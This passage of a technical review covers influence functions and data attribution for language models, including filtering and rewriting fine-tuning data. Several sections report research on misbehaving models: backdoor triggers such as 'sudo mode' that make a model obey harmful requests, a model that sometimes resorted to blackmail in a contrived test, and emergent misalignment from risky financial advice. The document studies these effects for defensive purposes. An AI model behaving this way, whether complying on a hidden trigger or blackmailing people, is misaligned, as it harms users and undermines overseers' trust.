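| A and B | 0.5 | −2.6 | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.4 | −1.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.3 | −2.1 | 3 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.2 | −3.1 | 4 | 4 |
| B and D | 0.1 | −3.3 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 0.0 | −4.8 | 6 | 6 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so Spearman's formula gives an LDS of 1 − 6 × 6/(6 × 35) = 0.83. The scores are too high for the subset with A and B because they count the shared lesson twice.

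Multiplying every score by 100 would leave the LDS unchanged, so a high LDS doesn't show that a method predicts the size of a change. Random subsets are also a poor test of whether a method predicts what happens when a developer removes every example of one kind. If the data contain ten copies of an example and each subset leaves out half the data, only about one subset in a thousand leaves out all ten.

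Noise also limits the score. If differences between seeds cause as much variance as differences between subsets, even perfect predictions have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs. Averaging ten runs per subset would raise this limit to 0.95. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies remove the same share of the data and handle seeds the same way.

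### When the effects of a group don't add up

LDS adds up individual scores, and so does a developer who uses them to decide which thousand examples to delete. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, show how this sum can go wrong even if each score is correct. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ) be the predicted change in the parameters after removing example i, and let u_S be the sum of these changes over a group S. They keep the second-order term in the query's response:

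$$q(\theta_{\text{without }S})-q(\theta) \approx \nabla q\cdot u_S + \tfrac12\,u_S^\top H_q\,u_S$$

H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of the query. The first term is the usual sum of individual effects. The second term contains a product for every pair of examples, so it depends on which examples appear together in the group.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ = 0, and the query is the test loss ½(1 − θ)². The training data contain two near copies of a mislabelled example. Removing either one raises θ by 0.5, and removing both raises it by 1. The first-order formula predicts that removing one lowers the loss by 0.5 and removing both lowers it by 1, but the actual reductions are 0.375 and 0.5. The second removal lowers the loss by less because the first has already corrected most of the error, and the extra term accounts for this exactly.

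For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that the sign of a pair's product depends on the labels. Two similar examples are partly redundant if they have the same label, but if their labels differ, adding both improves the model by more than the sum of their separate effects, because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

Their correction still assumes that the parameter changes add up. This assumption fails in the earlier ridge regression with two copies of C, where the query is linear in the parameters, so H_q and the new term are both zero. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) instead corrects the parameter change, but its main results cover linear models, and the method was less accurate on nonlinear ones.

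Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on six combinations of datasets and models. The largest model was ResNet-9, a small image network. The new term improved the rank correlation in all six. They also used the term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it penalises examples that resemble those already chosen. This gave the best results on five of seven tasks, while ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection. They did not check the group effects they predicted for Llama against retraining.

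### Finding known examples in fine-tuning data

A recovery test avoids most of the retraining. Researchers mark the examples they believe caused a behaviour and count how many rank near the top by influence score. The result depends on whether that belief is correct. A method can pass by recognising a topic or writing style, and a highly ranked but unmarked example counts as a mistake even if it did affect the output.

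Most of the evidence in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* comes from tests of this kind. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct with adapters on three tasks:

- In the harmful data task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and looked for the sources of harmful answers.
- In the class task, they used 1,000 examples of emotions, sentence transformations or arithmetic problems, and expected the most influential ones to belong to the query's class.
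- In the backdoor task, they added trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" to harmful requests that the model learned to obey, and looked for examples with the query's trigger.

The table gives the coverage for Llama-2. If a category has 100 examples, coverage is the share of the top 100 that belong to it.

| Examples to find | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
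| 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones | 13.4% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.3% |
| Same emotion (5 classes) | 23.3% | 23.4% | 27.5% | 48.0% |
| Same sentence transformation (10 classes) | 12.6% | 12.9% | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| Same kind of arithmetic problem (10 classes) | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Same trigger, with one trigger in the data | 73.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 99.9% |
| Same trigger, with five triggers in the data | 24.8% | 24.9% | 26.9% | 91.3% |

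A random ranking would cover 8% of the harmful examples, so the gradient methods did little better than chance there. For one question about insider trading, DataInf's top example was about recycling paper, while the other two gradient methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. The top example by hidden-state similarity was a set of instructions for identity theft.

These results show that the gradient methods are poor at finding examples of the same kind, but those may not be the examples that changed the answer most. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen using hidden states produced better models. Li and colleagues did not test whether any method could predict the effect of removing an example.

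### DATE-LM

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (*DATE-LM*, 2025) made it harder to pass recovery tests by superficial matching. In one test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A second version added toxic requests paired with refusals, which resemble the unsafe examples but have safe answers. In another test, they replaced names in the data to reduce the overlap in wording, for instance changing Microsoft to Google, and then looked for the training examples behind a model's factual answers.

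The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B. The first two columns of numbers are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over several unsafe datasets. The last column is the share of relevant examples that appeared in the top 50.

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, refusals added | Sources of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
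| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| BM25 | not tested | not tested | 0.236 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not applicable |

Adding refusals hurt every attribution method but hardly affected WildGuard. The methods ranked many refusals as if they were unsafe examples. Training on a refusal should make a harmful answer to a similar request less probable, so these rankings look like errors, although only retraining could confirm this. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples could remove some of the data that made the model safer.

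No method was best at everything. Gradient cosine found the sources of facts slightly more often than hidden states did. But when Jiao and colleagues used these kinds of methods to select fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, the model scored 58.4 on MMLU with gradient cosine, 60.0 with LESS, and 62.4 with a weighted version of hidden-state similarity. Three random selections averaged 60.2 and ranged from 59.4 to 60.9, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

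### A controlled study of pretraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check that the marked examples had taught the model something. They studied pretraining, not fine-tuning, in GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

They first removed from the corpus every sentence their filters could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and tested whether influence functions would find the removed sentences. For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version and on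 the incorrect one.

The table gives the highest precision in the top ten for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of general text.

| Pattern or fact | Best influence method |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative context | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
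| Facts linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland | 35% |

For a model trained on Wikipedia, precision on facts reached only 26%. BM25, a keyword search method, found sentences containing reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, because comparing the two versions of a query isolates the pronoun. A developer who already knows which word matters may therefore do better with a text search. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other tests.

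The facts were also hard to isolate. Filtering lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and in the general corpus the full model had learned only 52 facts that the filtered model had not. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned just one of its two names. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23" were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

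Even when precision is low, the other top-ranked sentences may be relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but may help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such sentences matter. They trained five small models on Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by influence for 15 grammatical patterns. Sentences that contained the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential.

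Dai and colleagues then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern and trained again. For every pattern and model, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. A recovery test would have counted all of these influential sentences as mistakes, even though as a group they contributed to the models' accuracy.

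### Does better curvature give better predictions?

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions failed on their chat models: approximating the inverse Hessian introduced errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and influence functions are defined by changes in parameters rather than behaviour.

On the approximation, they point out that LiSSA gave nearly the same results as gradient dot products, which ignore curvature. They argue that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with adapters has low rank, so most directions are flat and the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping λ. This follows only if λ is also large compared with the curvature. In a direction whose curvature is 10λ, the correct factor is 1/(11λ), not 1/λ. A low-rank Hessian has few such directions, but the training gradients lie in them, because the gradients and the Gauss–Newton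 Hessian are both built from the gradients of the model's outputs. Their illustration also uses randomly generated matrices, not the Hessians of the fine-tuned models.

In the most direct test of how the choice of curvature matrix affects the scores, *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. The networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For each setting, they drew 100 subsets containing half the data and trained 50 models on each. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton Hessian gave the highest LDS, followed by a version that treats layers separately, then EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC, which lacks EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues.

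Hong and colleagues also measured how much each approximation contributed to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. The table gives these shares for an eight-layer network.

| Approximation | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
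| Use EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Drop the eigenvalue correction, leaving K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative entry means this step slightly improved the LDS. Early in training, most of the drop in LDS came from using the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which practical methods for language models nearly always use. This could matter for short fine-tuning runs, but the networks had layers of only 16 units, and fine-tuning starts from a model that already fits much of its data. The differences between methods also narrowed as training approached convergence.

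For language models, the benefit of curvature is smaller or less certain. In DATE-LM's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, EK-FAC scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the gradient dot product. On Pythia-1B, it scored 0.05 higher at finding unsafe examples, but slightly lower once the data included refusals, and it was no better at finding the sources of facts. Scaling the gradients to unit length helped much more, raising the Llama scores by 0.12 to 0.21. Li and colleagues attribute the failure they report to the Hessian, but they used unscaled dot products, so examples with large gradients may account for part of it.

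Sindlinger and colleagues scaled the gradients for every method, which makes their comparison of curvature fairer. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and plain gradients were consistently the weakest. But they note that plain gradients and EK-FAC often perform equally well in fine-tuning. Accurately computed curvature therefore seems to improve predictions, but the improvement from EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model may be too small to justify the extra computation.

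### Unfinished training

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum. Li and colleagues tracked the scores across successive checkpoints and found them poor and unstable throughout fine-tuning. They suggest that gradients become less reliable near the end of training and that it is hard to tell whether a large model has converged.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling. If the learning rate decays suitably and training settles at any local minimum, the two methods agree except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes, among other things, that the loss is smooth and that training approaches the minimum fast enough. In a small regression experiment, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component hardly affected the query. The correlation was lower early in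 training, so influence functions can still be inaccurate for a short fine-tuning run.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. Over 50 queries, the average LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. SOURCE and EK-FAC both approximate curvature, but SOURCE also accounts for the length of training and changes during it, so its higher score supports the explanation based on convergence.

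The gap between SOURCE and MAGIC is much larger, and convergence may not be the main cause. The experiment follows the design of the original MAGIC study, and that design favours a method that differentiates one particular run. Quirke and colleagues also did not test plain gradients, so we can't tell from their results how much of EK-FAC's score comes from its curvature correction. They advise developers to use the method closest to unrolled differentiation that they have the compute to run.

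Li and colleagues' influence scores did not improve at later fine-tuning checkpoints, which suggests that unfinished training was not the main problem in their tests.

### Parameter changes and behaviour

Li and colleagues think the most fundamental problem is how influence is defined. They fine-tuned Llama-2 separately on harmful and harmless examples, and the parameters moved the same distance, 0.13, in both cases. But the share of harmful requests the model obeyed rose by about 91 percentage points after harmful training and by only 0.2 points after harmless training. They conclude that changes in parameters may not reliably reflect changes in behaviour.

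The distance alone can't establish this, because an influence score also depends on the direction of the parameter change. Suppose one dataset moves a model's two parameters by (0.13, 0) and another moves them by (0, 0.13). Both moves have the same length, but if the query's gradient is (1, 0), the first raises the query by 0.13 and the second leaves it unchanged. The full formula accounts for direction by multiplying the parameter change by the query's gradient.

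MAGIC's accuracy is further evidence against this explanation, since MAGIC also works through changes in parameters. The objection is stronger when applied to the query. Li and colleagues judged harmfulness by whether the model obeyed a request, while the influence methods used the loss on a particular answer. A method could predict that loss perfectly and still miss the examples that made the model start obeying.

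## What removing or rewriting the top-ranked examples does

Deleting or editing the top-ranked examples may not change how the model behaves, even if influence scores accurately predict small changes in a log-probability. The behaviour changes only if the log-probability tracks it, the effects of many examples add up, and the remaining data doesn't produce the same behaviour.

### Filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data

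Rosser, Lee and colleagues tested deletion in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning with 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. They fine-tuned adapters on their sample of about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models:

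- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political views
- leaning towards the views of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user.

They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. They then ranked the training examples in four ways:

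- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence.
- A probe, which is a linear classifier, looked for the behaviour in the model's activations. It had learned from answers that OLMo 3 32B wrote to show either the behaviour or its opposite.
- An activation method compared how fine-tuning had changed the activations on a training example with how it had changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour.
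- A language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5.

For each ranking, Rosser and colleagues removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples, fine-tuned the mid-trained model again, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Removing the top-ranked examples clearly reduced only refusal. For the other behaviours, removing the top 10% worked no better than random removal, and removing the top 25% left most of the behaviour in place.

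Removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. This is the most surprising result, because only about 50 of the 25,000 examples combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling".

The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so the fine-tuning had probably gone badly in that run. For the behaviour of presenting both sides, Rosser and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of the judge's top-ranked examples. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

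### A control with a known cause

To check whether their rankings could work at all, Rosser and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it selected and retrained the model.

| Method of removal | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
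|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

Filtering can therefore remove a behaviour that comes from one recognisable kind of example, as Kowal and colleagues also found with Concept Influence. EK-FAC did poorly even in this case, where its advantage over random removal was only about one standard error with 800 answers per model, before counting variation between training runs. It removed more of the financial examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so a test of how many of those examples each method found would have wrongly ranked EK-FAC higher.

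The control is easier than the main experiment because a judge can recognise risky financial advice by reading it. The judge's instructions also suit some behaviours better than others, because only the description of the behaviour changed between searches. The judge always had to ignore the topic and look for signs such as compliance, deference and hedging, which have little to do with bold text.

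### Where the habits come from

Next, Rosser and colleagues fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less common than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase. Refusal returned when they added examples to the coding data from the quarter of the full sample that the judge or probe ranked highest for refusal. Since removing these examples also reduces refusal, this is good evidence that they cause it.

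Rosser and colleagues offer two explanations for the other behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach them through small effects spread over nearly all the data. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have them as part of an assistant persona (a consistent character it can adopt), which almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's answers may bring out. The coding experiment fits both explanations, because the coding answers could also contain traces of every behaviour.

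Other tests support the second explanation for most of the behaviours. The mid-trained model often strays from the question, and it gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the short fine-tuning. When the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, it came closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour, and for some the difference disappeared. They also cut off answers from the official fine-tuned OLMo 3 just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It usually showed the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings.

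Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught those two behaviors. But filtering reduced refusal and did not reduce validating feelings, so the mid-trained model's existing behavior can't explain every case where filtering failed.

### Objections and a partial replication

One reader found the study's title misleading, and the authors agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another, Kyle O'Brien of the safety lab Geodesic Research, pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles its fine-tuning data. A former leader of OLMo's post-training had told him that the line between the two stages was blurring. If so, filtering only the fine-tuning data leaves many similar examples in the mid-training data.

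The researchers agreed, and said this was why they had repeated some experiments starting from the model before mid-training. That model needed four times as much training to act as an assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially removing 10% of the data to reduce validation of feelings. But the models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, so part of the improvement may come from weaker fine-tuning.

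A third reader had worked on "phantom transfer", in which a model picks up a preference, for example for Catholicism, even after researchers remove every example that seems to express it. They suggested that the features that evoke a persona are spread through the text in ways that people can't interpret. One author found this reasonable for OLMo but doubted it for phantom transfer, because an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document slightly favours the religion.

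The sharpest disagreement is over bold text. Rosser and colleagues removed the bold markers from the training data and found that the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude found that removing the markers did reduce bold text if the right examples were edited, and understood Rosser and colleagues to have edited only the coding data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the model's answers before fine-tuning, while Rosser and colleagues found it in 29% before and 96% after. If the 69% and 96% figures are both right, fine-tuning added 27 percentage points instead of 67, and the model already had most of the habit. The reader used a chat format and possibly different questions, and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

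### Redundancy

When many examples teach the same habit, removing some of them changes little, however good the ranking is. Suppose the share of a model's answers that show a habit is n/(n + 500), where n is the number of training examples that teach it. A developer removes 2,500 examples from a dataset of 25,000.

| | 500 examples teach the habit | 10,000 examples teach the habit |
|---|---|---|
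| No removal | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Remove 2,500 at random | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| Remove 2,500 with a perfect ranking | 0% | 93.8% |

With 10,000 such examples, a perfect ranking beats random removal by only one percentage point. The influence scores would still be roughly accurate, since the scores of the 2,500 removed examples add up to a predicted fall of 1.1 points, close to the actual fall of 1.5. But each score is tiny, and a developer who looks only at the ranking can't see that. Adding up the scores before retraining would give some warning that the effect will be small, if the method estimates the size of effects as well as their order.

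Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) similarly argues that training data attribution works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not for those that any large enough part of the data would produce.

Its experiments replaced answers as well as deleting examples. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and in a contrived test it sometimes resorted to blackmail. These traits did not persist when the same prompts were paired with OLMo's original answers, which other models had written, so the answers caused the difference.

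The researchers then selected 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts about the date. Using OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubts. But dropping the 734 prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved role-play.

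The remaining Gemini answers were apparently enough to teach the trait, unless other examples taught the opposite. Many different groups of Gemini answers were each enough to increase blackmail, including a group of 89 that made up less than 1% of the data. Redundancy among the answers doesn't explain a third trait, expressing negative emotion when a user keeps saying that an answer is wrong. That trait depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on which model had written the answers.

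### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

Rewriting an example changes a model more than deleting it does, even in a simple case. In the earlier ridge regression, eight points with the target 1 and one with the target 0 give the parameter θ₁ a value of 0.8. The table shows three ways to change one of the eight.

| Change to one point | New value of θ₁ | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.778 | −0.022 |
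| Double its weight | 0.818 | +0.018 |
| Change its target from 1 to 0 | 0.700 | −0.100 |

The model already fits the point fairly well, with an error of 0.2, so the point's weight makes little difference. The new target creates an error of 0.8 in the other direction.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these three changes in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. The behaviour they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four language models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data. They then computed influence scores with EK-FAC, using the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 questions as the query.

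Researchers took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each 2.5% of the data. One of the highest-scoring examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with a refusal. One of the lowest-scoring was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", answered with a confident comparison.

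For each group, Luo and colleagues deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with either stock abstentions or stock statements of willingness to help. They made the same changes to random groups. Every run used the same data order, so reshuffling could not cause differences between runs.

Deleting or doubling the top-ranked examples had weak, inconsistent effects that did not reliably beat doing the same to random examples. Deleting the highest-scoring examples should make a model abstain less, but it sometimes made the model abstain more. Using other weights, or 1.25% or 5% of the data, showed no consistent pattern either.

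Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced answers with abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
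| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The opposite rewriting made the models abstain less, and again had a larger effect than rewriting random examples. Both effects generally grew as more examples were rewritten. The gains were largest for the kinds of unanswerable question in the query. For questions that only lacked context, rewriting influential examples did not consistently beat rewriting random ones. The models also abstained on more questions they could have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68% after the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten, and to 73% after random examples were rewritten.

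A developer may not need to compute the scores on the model they plan to train. Examples chosen with OLMo2-1B were generally also better targets than random ones for the other three models, although the size of the effect varied.

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast for refusing harmful requests. After they rewrote the top-ranked examples for OLMo2-7B as refusals, the model's score on harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 79% to 88%. But its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, fell from 52% to 25%. Rewriting random examples hardly changed either score.

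### Why rewriting doesn't vindicate the formula

Deletion and doubling test the influence formula's own prediction, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments it mostly failed. Rewriting replaces the example z with a different one, z̃, and to first order its effect on the query is:

$$\Delta q \approx \text{score}(\tilde z) - \text{score}(z)$$

In the ridge regression, the point has a score of +0.02 with the target 1 and −0.08 with the target 0, so the actual effect of changing the target from 1 to 0 is the difference, −0.10. The experiment ranked examples only by score(z), the score with the original answer. Subtracting this score works against the aim for the highest-scoring examples, because rewriting them removes answers that supposedly encouraged abstention. Rewriting these examples could work better than rewriting random ones only if their new answers had unusually large effects, which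 the original scores don't measure.

The ranking seems to find prompts whose answers strongly affect the model's output on the query, in either direction. In Ren and Sutherland's terms, the kernel K between the example and the query may be large, and rewriting the answer changes the residual G. Two results fit this interpretation. When the new answers were abstentions, ranking by the absolute value of the score worked about as well as ranking by the signed score. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with these new answers, the lowest scores changed sign and rose the most. The second result is weaker evidence because it relies on the same formula as the original scores.

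The result may have a simpler explanation. Many of the selected prompts looked unanswerable, and pairing such prompts with a stock abstention is an obvious way to teach a model to abstain. Luo and colleagues partly tested this by using a probe for unanswerable questions to choose the examples. The probe did about as well as EK-FAC when the new answers discouraged abstention, but much worse when they encouraged it, probably because many of the examples it chose already had abstaining answers. TRAK and gradient similarity also did worse than EK-FAC overall. The comparison doesn't include a language model judge, which did best in Rosser and colleagues' control.

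### Choosing reasoning examples

Some developers use influence scores to decide which training examples to keep, to make a model more accurate. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, tried this on LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO and identified the test problems that the model had started to get right and those it had started to get wrong. They then scored each training example by its influence on the model's answers to both groups.

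Their best version removed the 10% of examples that contributed little to the correct answers and most to the wrong ones. They compared it with random removal and two simple baselines. Mid-PPL keeps examples that are neither very easy nor very hard for the model to predict, and RDS+ keeps examples whose hidden states resemble those of the target problems. The table shows accuracy on three other mathematics tests.

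| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, chosen by influence | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| 90%, chosen by RDS+ | 80.2% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 90%, chosen by Mid-PPL | 80.5% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 90%, chosen at random | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% |

Influence selection came first or tied for first on all three tests, but mostly by small margins. On AMC23, where the model tried each of 40 problems eight times, influence selection led to two more correct answers out of 320 than random selection did. On GSM8K, it beat Mid-PPL by about eight of 1,319 problems. Two other versions of influence selection, each using only one of the two groups of test problems, scored below both Mid-PPL and RDS+ on GSM8K.

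Humane and colleagues trained only one model for each selection, so these gaps could easily be noise. When they used the same selections to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, no method was consistently best. Influence selection therefore did not clearly beat the simple baselines. An advantage may also be hard to show on LIMO, because its creators had already removed most of the weaker examples.

### Telling the explanations apart

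Filtering may have failed because many examples teach the same habit, the model already had it, the query doesn't match the behaviour, or the scores are inaccurate.

The best-supported explanation for most of OLMo's habits is that the model had them before fine-tuning. Refusal and validating feelings are exceptions, because the mid-trained model showed neither when it continued an assistant's answer. Redundancy among the training examples is a plausible explanation for validating feelings, but it is unproven because the rankings may have missed the responsible examples. The evidence for redundancy is stronger for the doubts about the date, because replacing the answers to a set of prompts removed those doubts, while dropping the same prompts didn't.

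A poor query can't fully explain the failure on OLMo, because the probe and the judge also failed, and neither uses a log-probability. The query could still matter in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where the scores predict the log-probability of short abstaining sentences but the test counts how often a model abstains. Inaccurate scores probably contribute there too, since EK-FAC only weakly predicted the results of retraining in Quirke and colleagues' tests.

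A developer could separate all four with one experiment. They would keep every prompt, replace all the answers with those of a model that lacks the habit, and fine-tune on these neutral answers. They would then restore the original answers for either the top-ranked 2% of prompts or a random 2%, and fine-tune again from the same starting model. After each run, they would measure the behaviour and the query's log-probability.

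| Explanation | Neutral answers only | Original answers restored for the top-ranked 2% | Original answers restored for a random 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model already had the habit | Habit appears | Little change | Little change |
| Many examples teach it | No habit | Habit appears | Habit also appears, perhaps more weakly |
| The query doesn't match the habit | No habit | Log-probability rises, but the habit stays absent | Neither changes much |
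| The scores are inaccurate | No habit | Neither changes much | Neither changes much |

In the last two cases, restoring all the original answers should bring the habit back. If it doesn't, the answers weren't the cause. A negative result with 2% could also mean the group was too small, so the developer would need to test several sizes, repeating the runs at each. Google DeepMind's experiments come closest to this design, but the researchers chose groups by guessing which subjects mattered rather than by influence score.

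## How preference pairs move a model's answers

In SFT, each example pushes the model towards one answer. A preference pair pushes it towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the two pushes can interfere. The chosen answer often becomes less probable during training, and sometimes the model learns the opposite of what the pairs were meant to teach.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the SFT model. The best model for this goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Solving for r gives the reward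 that any model π implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. In the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, the probability that a person prefers one answer is σ(m), where m is the difference in reward and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the choice in the dataset:

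$$L = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen answer, y⁺, and the rejected answer, y⁻. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making both answers less probable, as long as the log-probability of y⁻ falls further.

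The gradient is:

$$\nabla L = -\beta(1-a)\left[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\right], \qquad a = \sigma(m)$$

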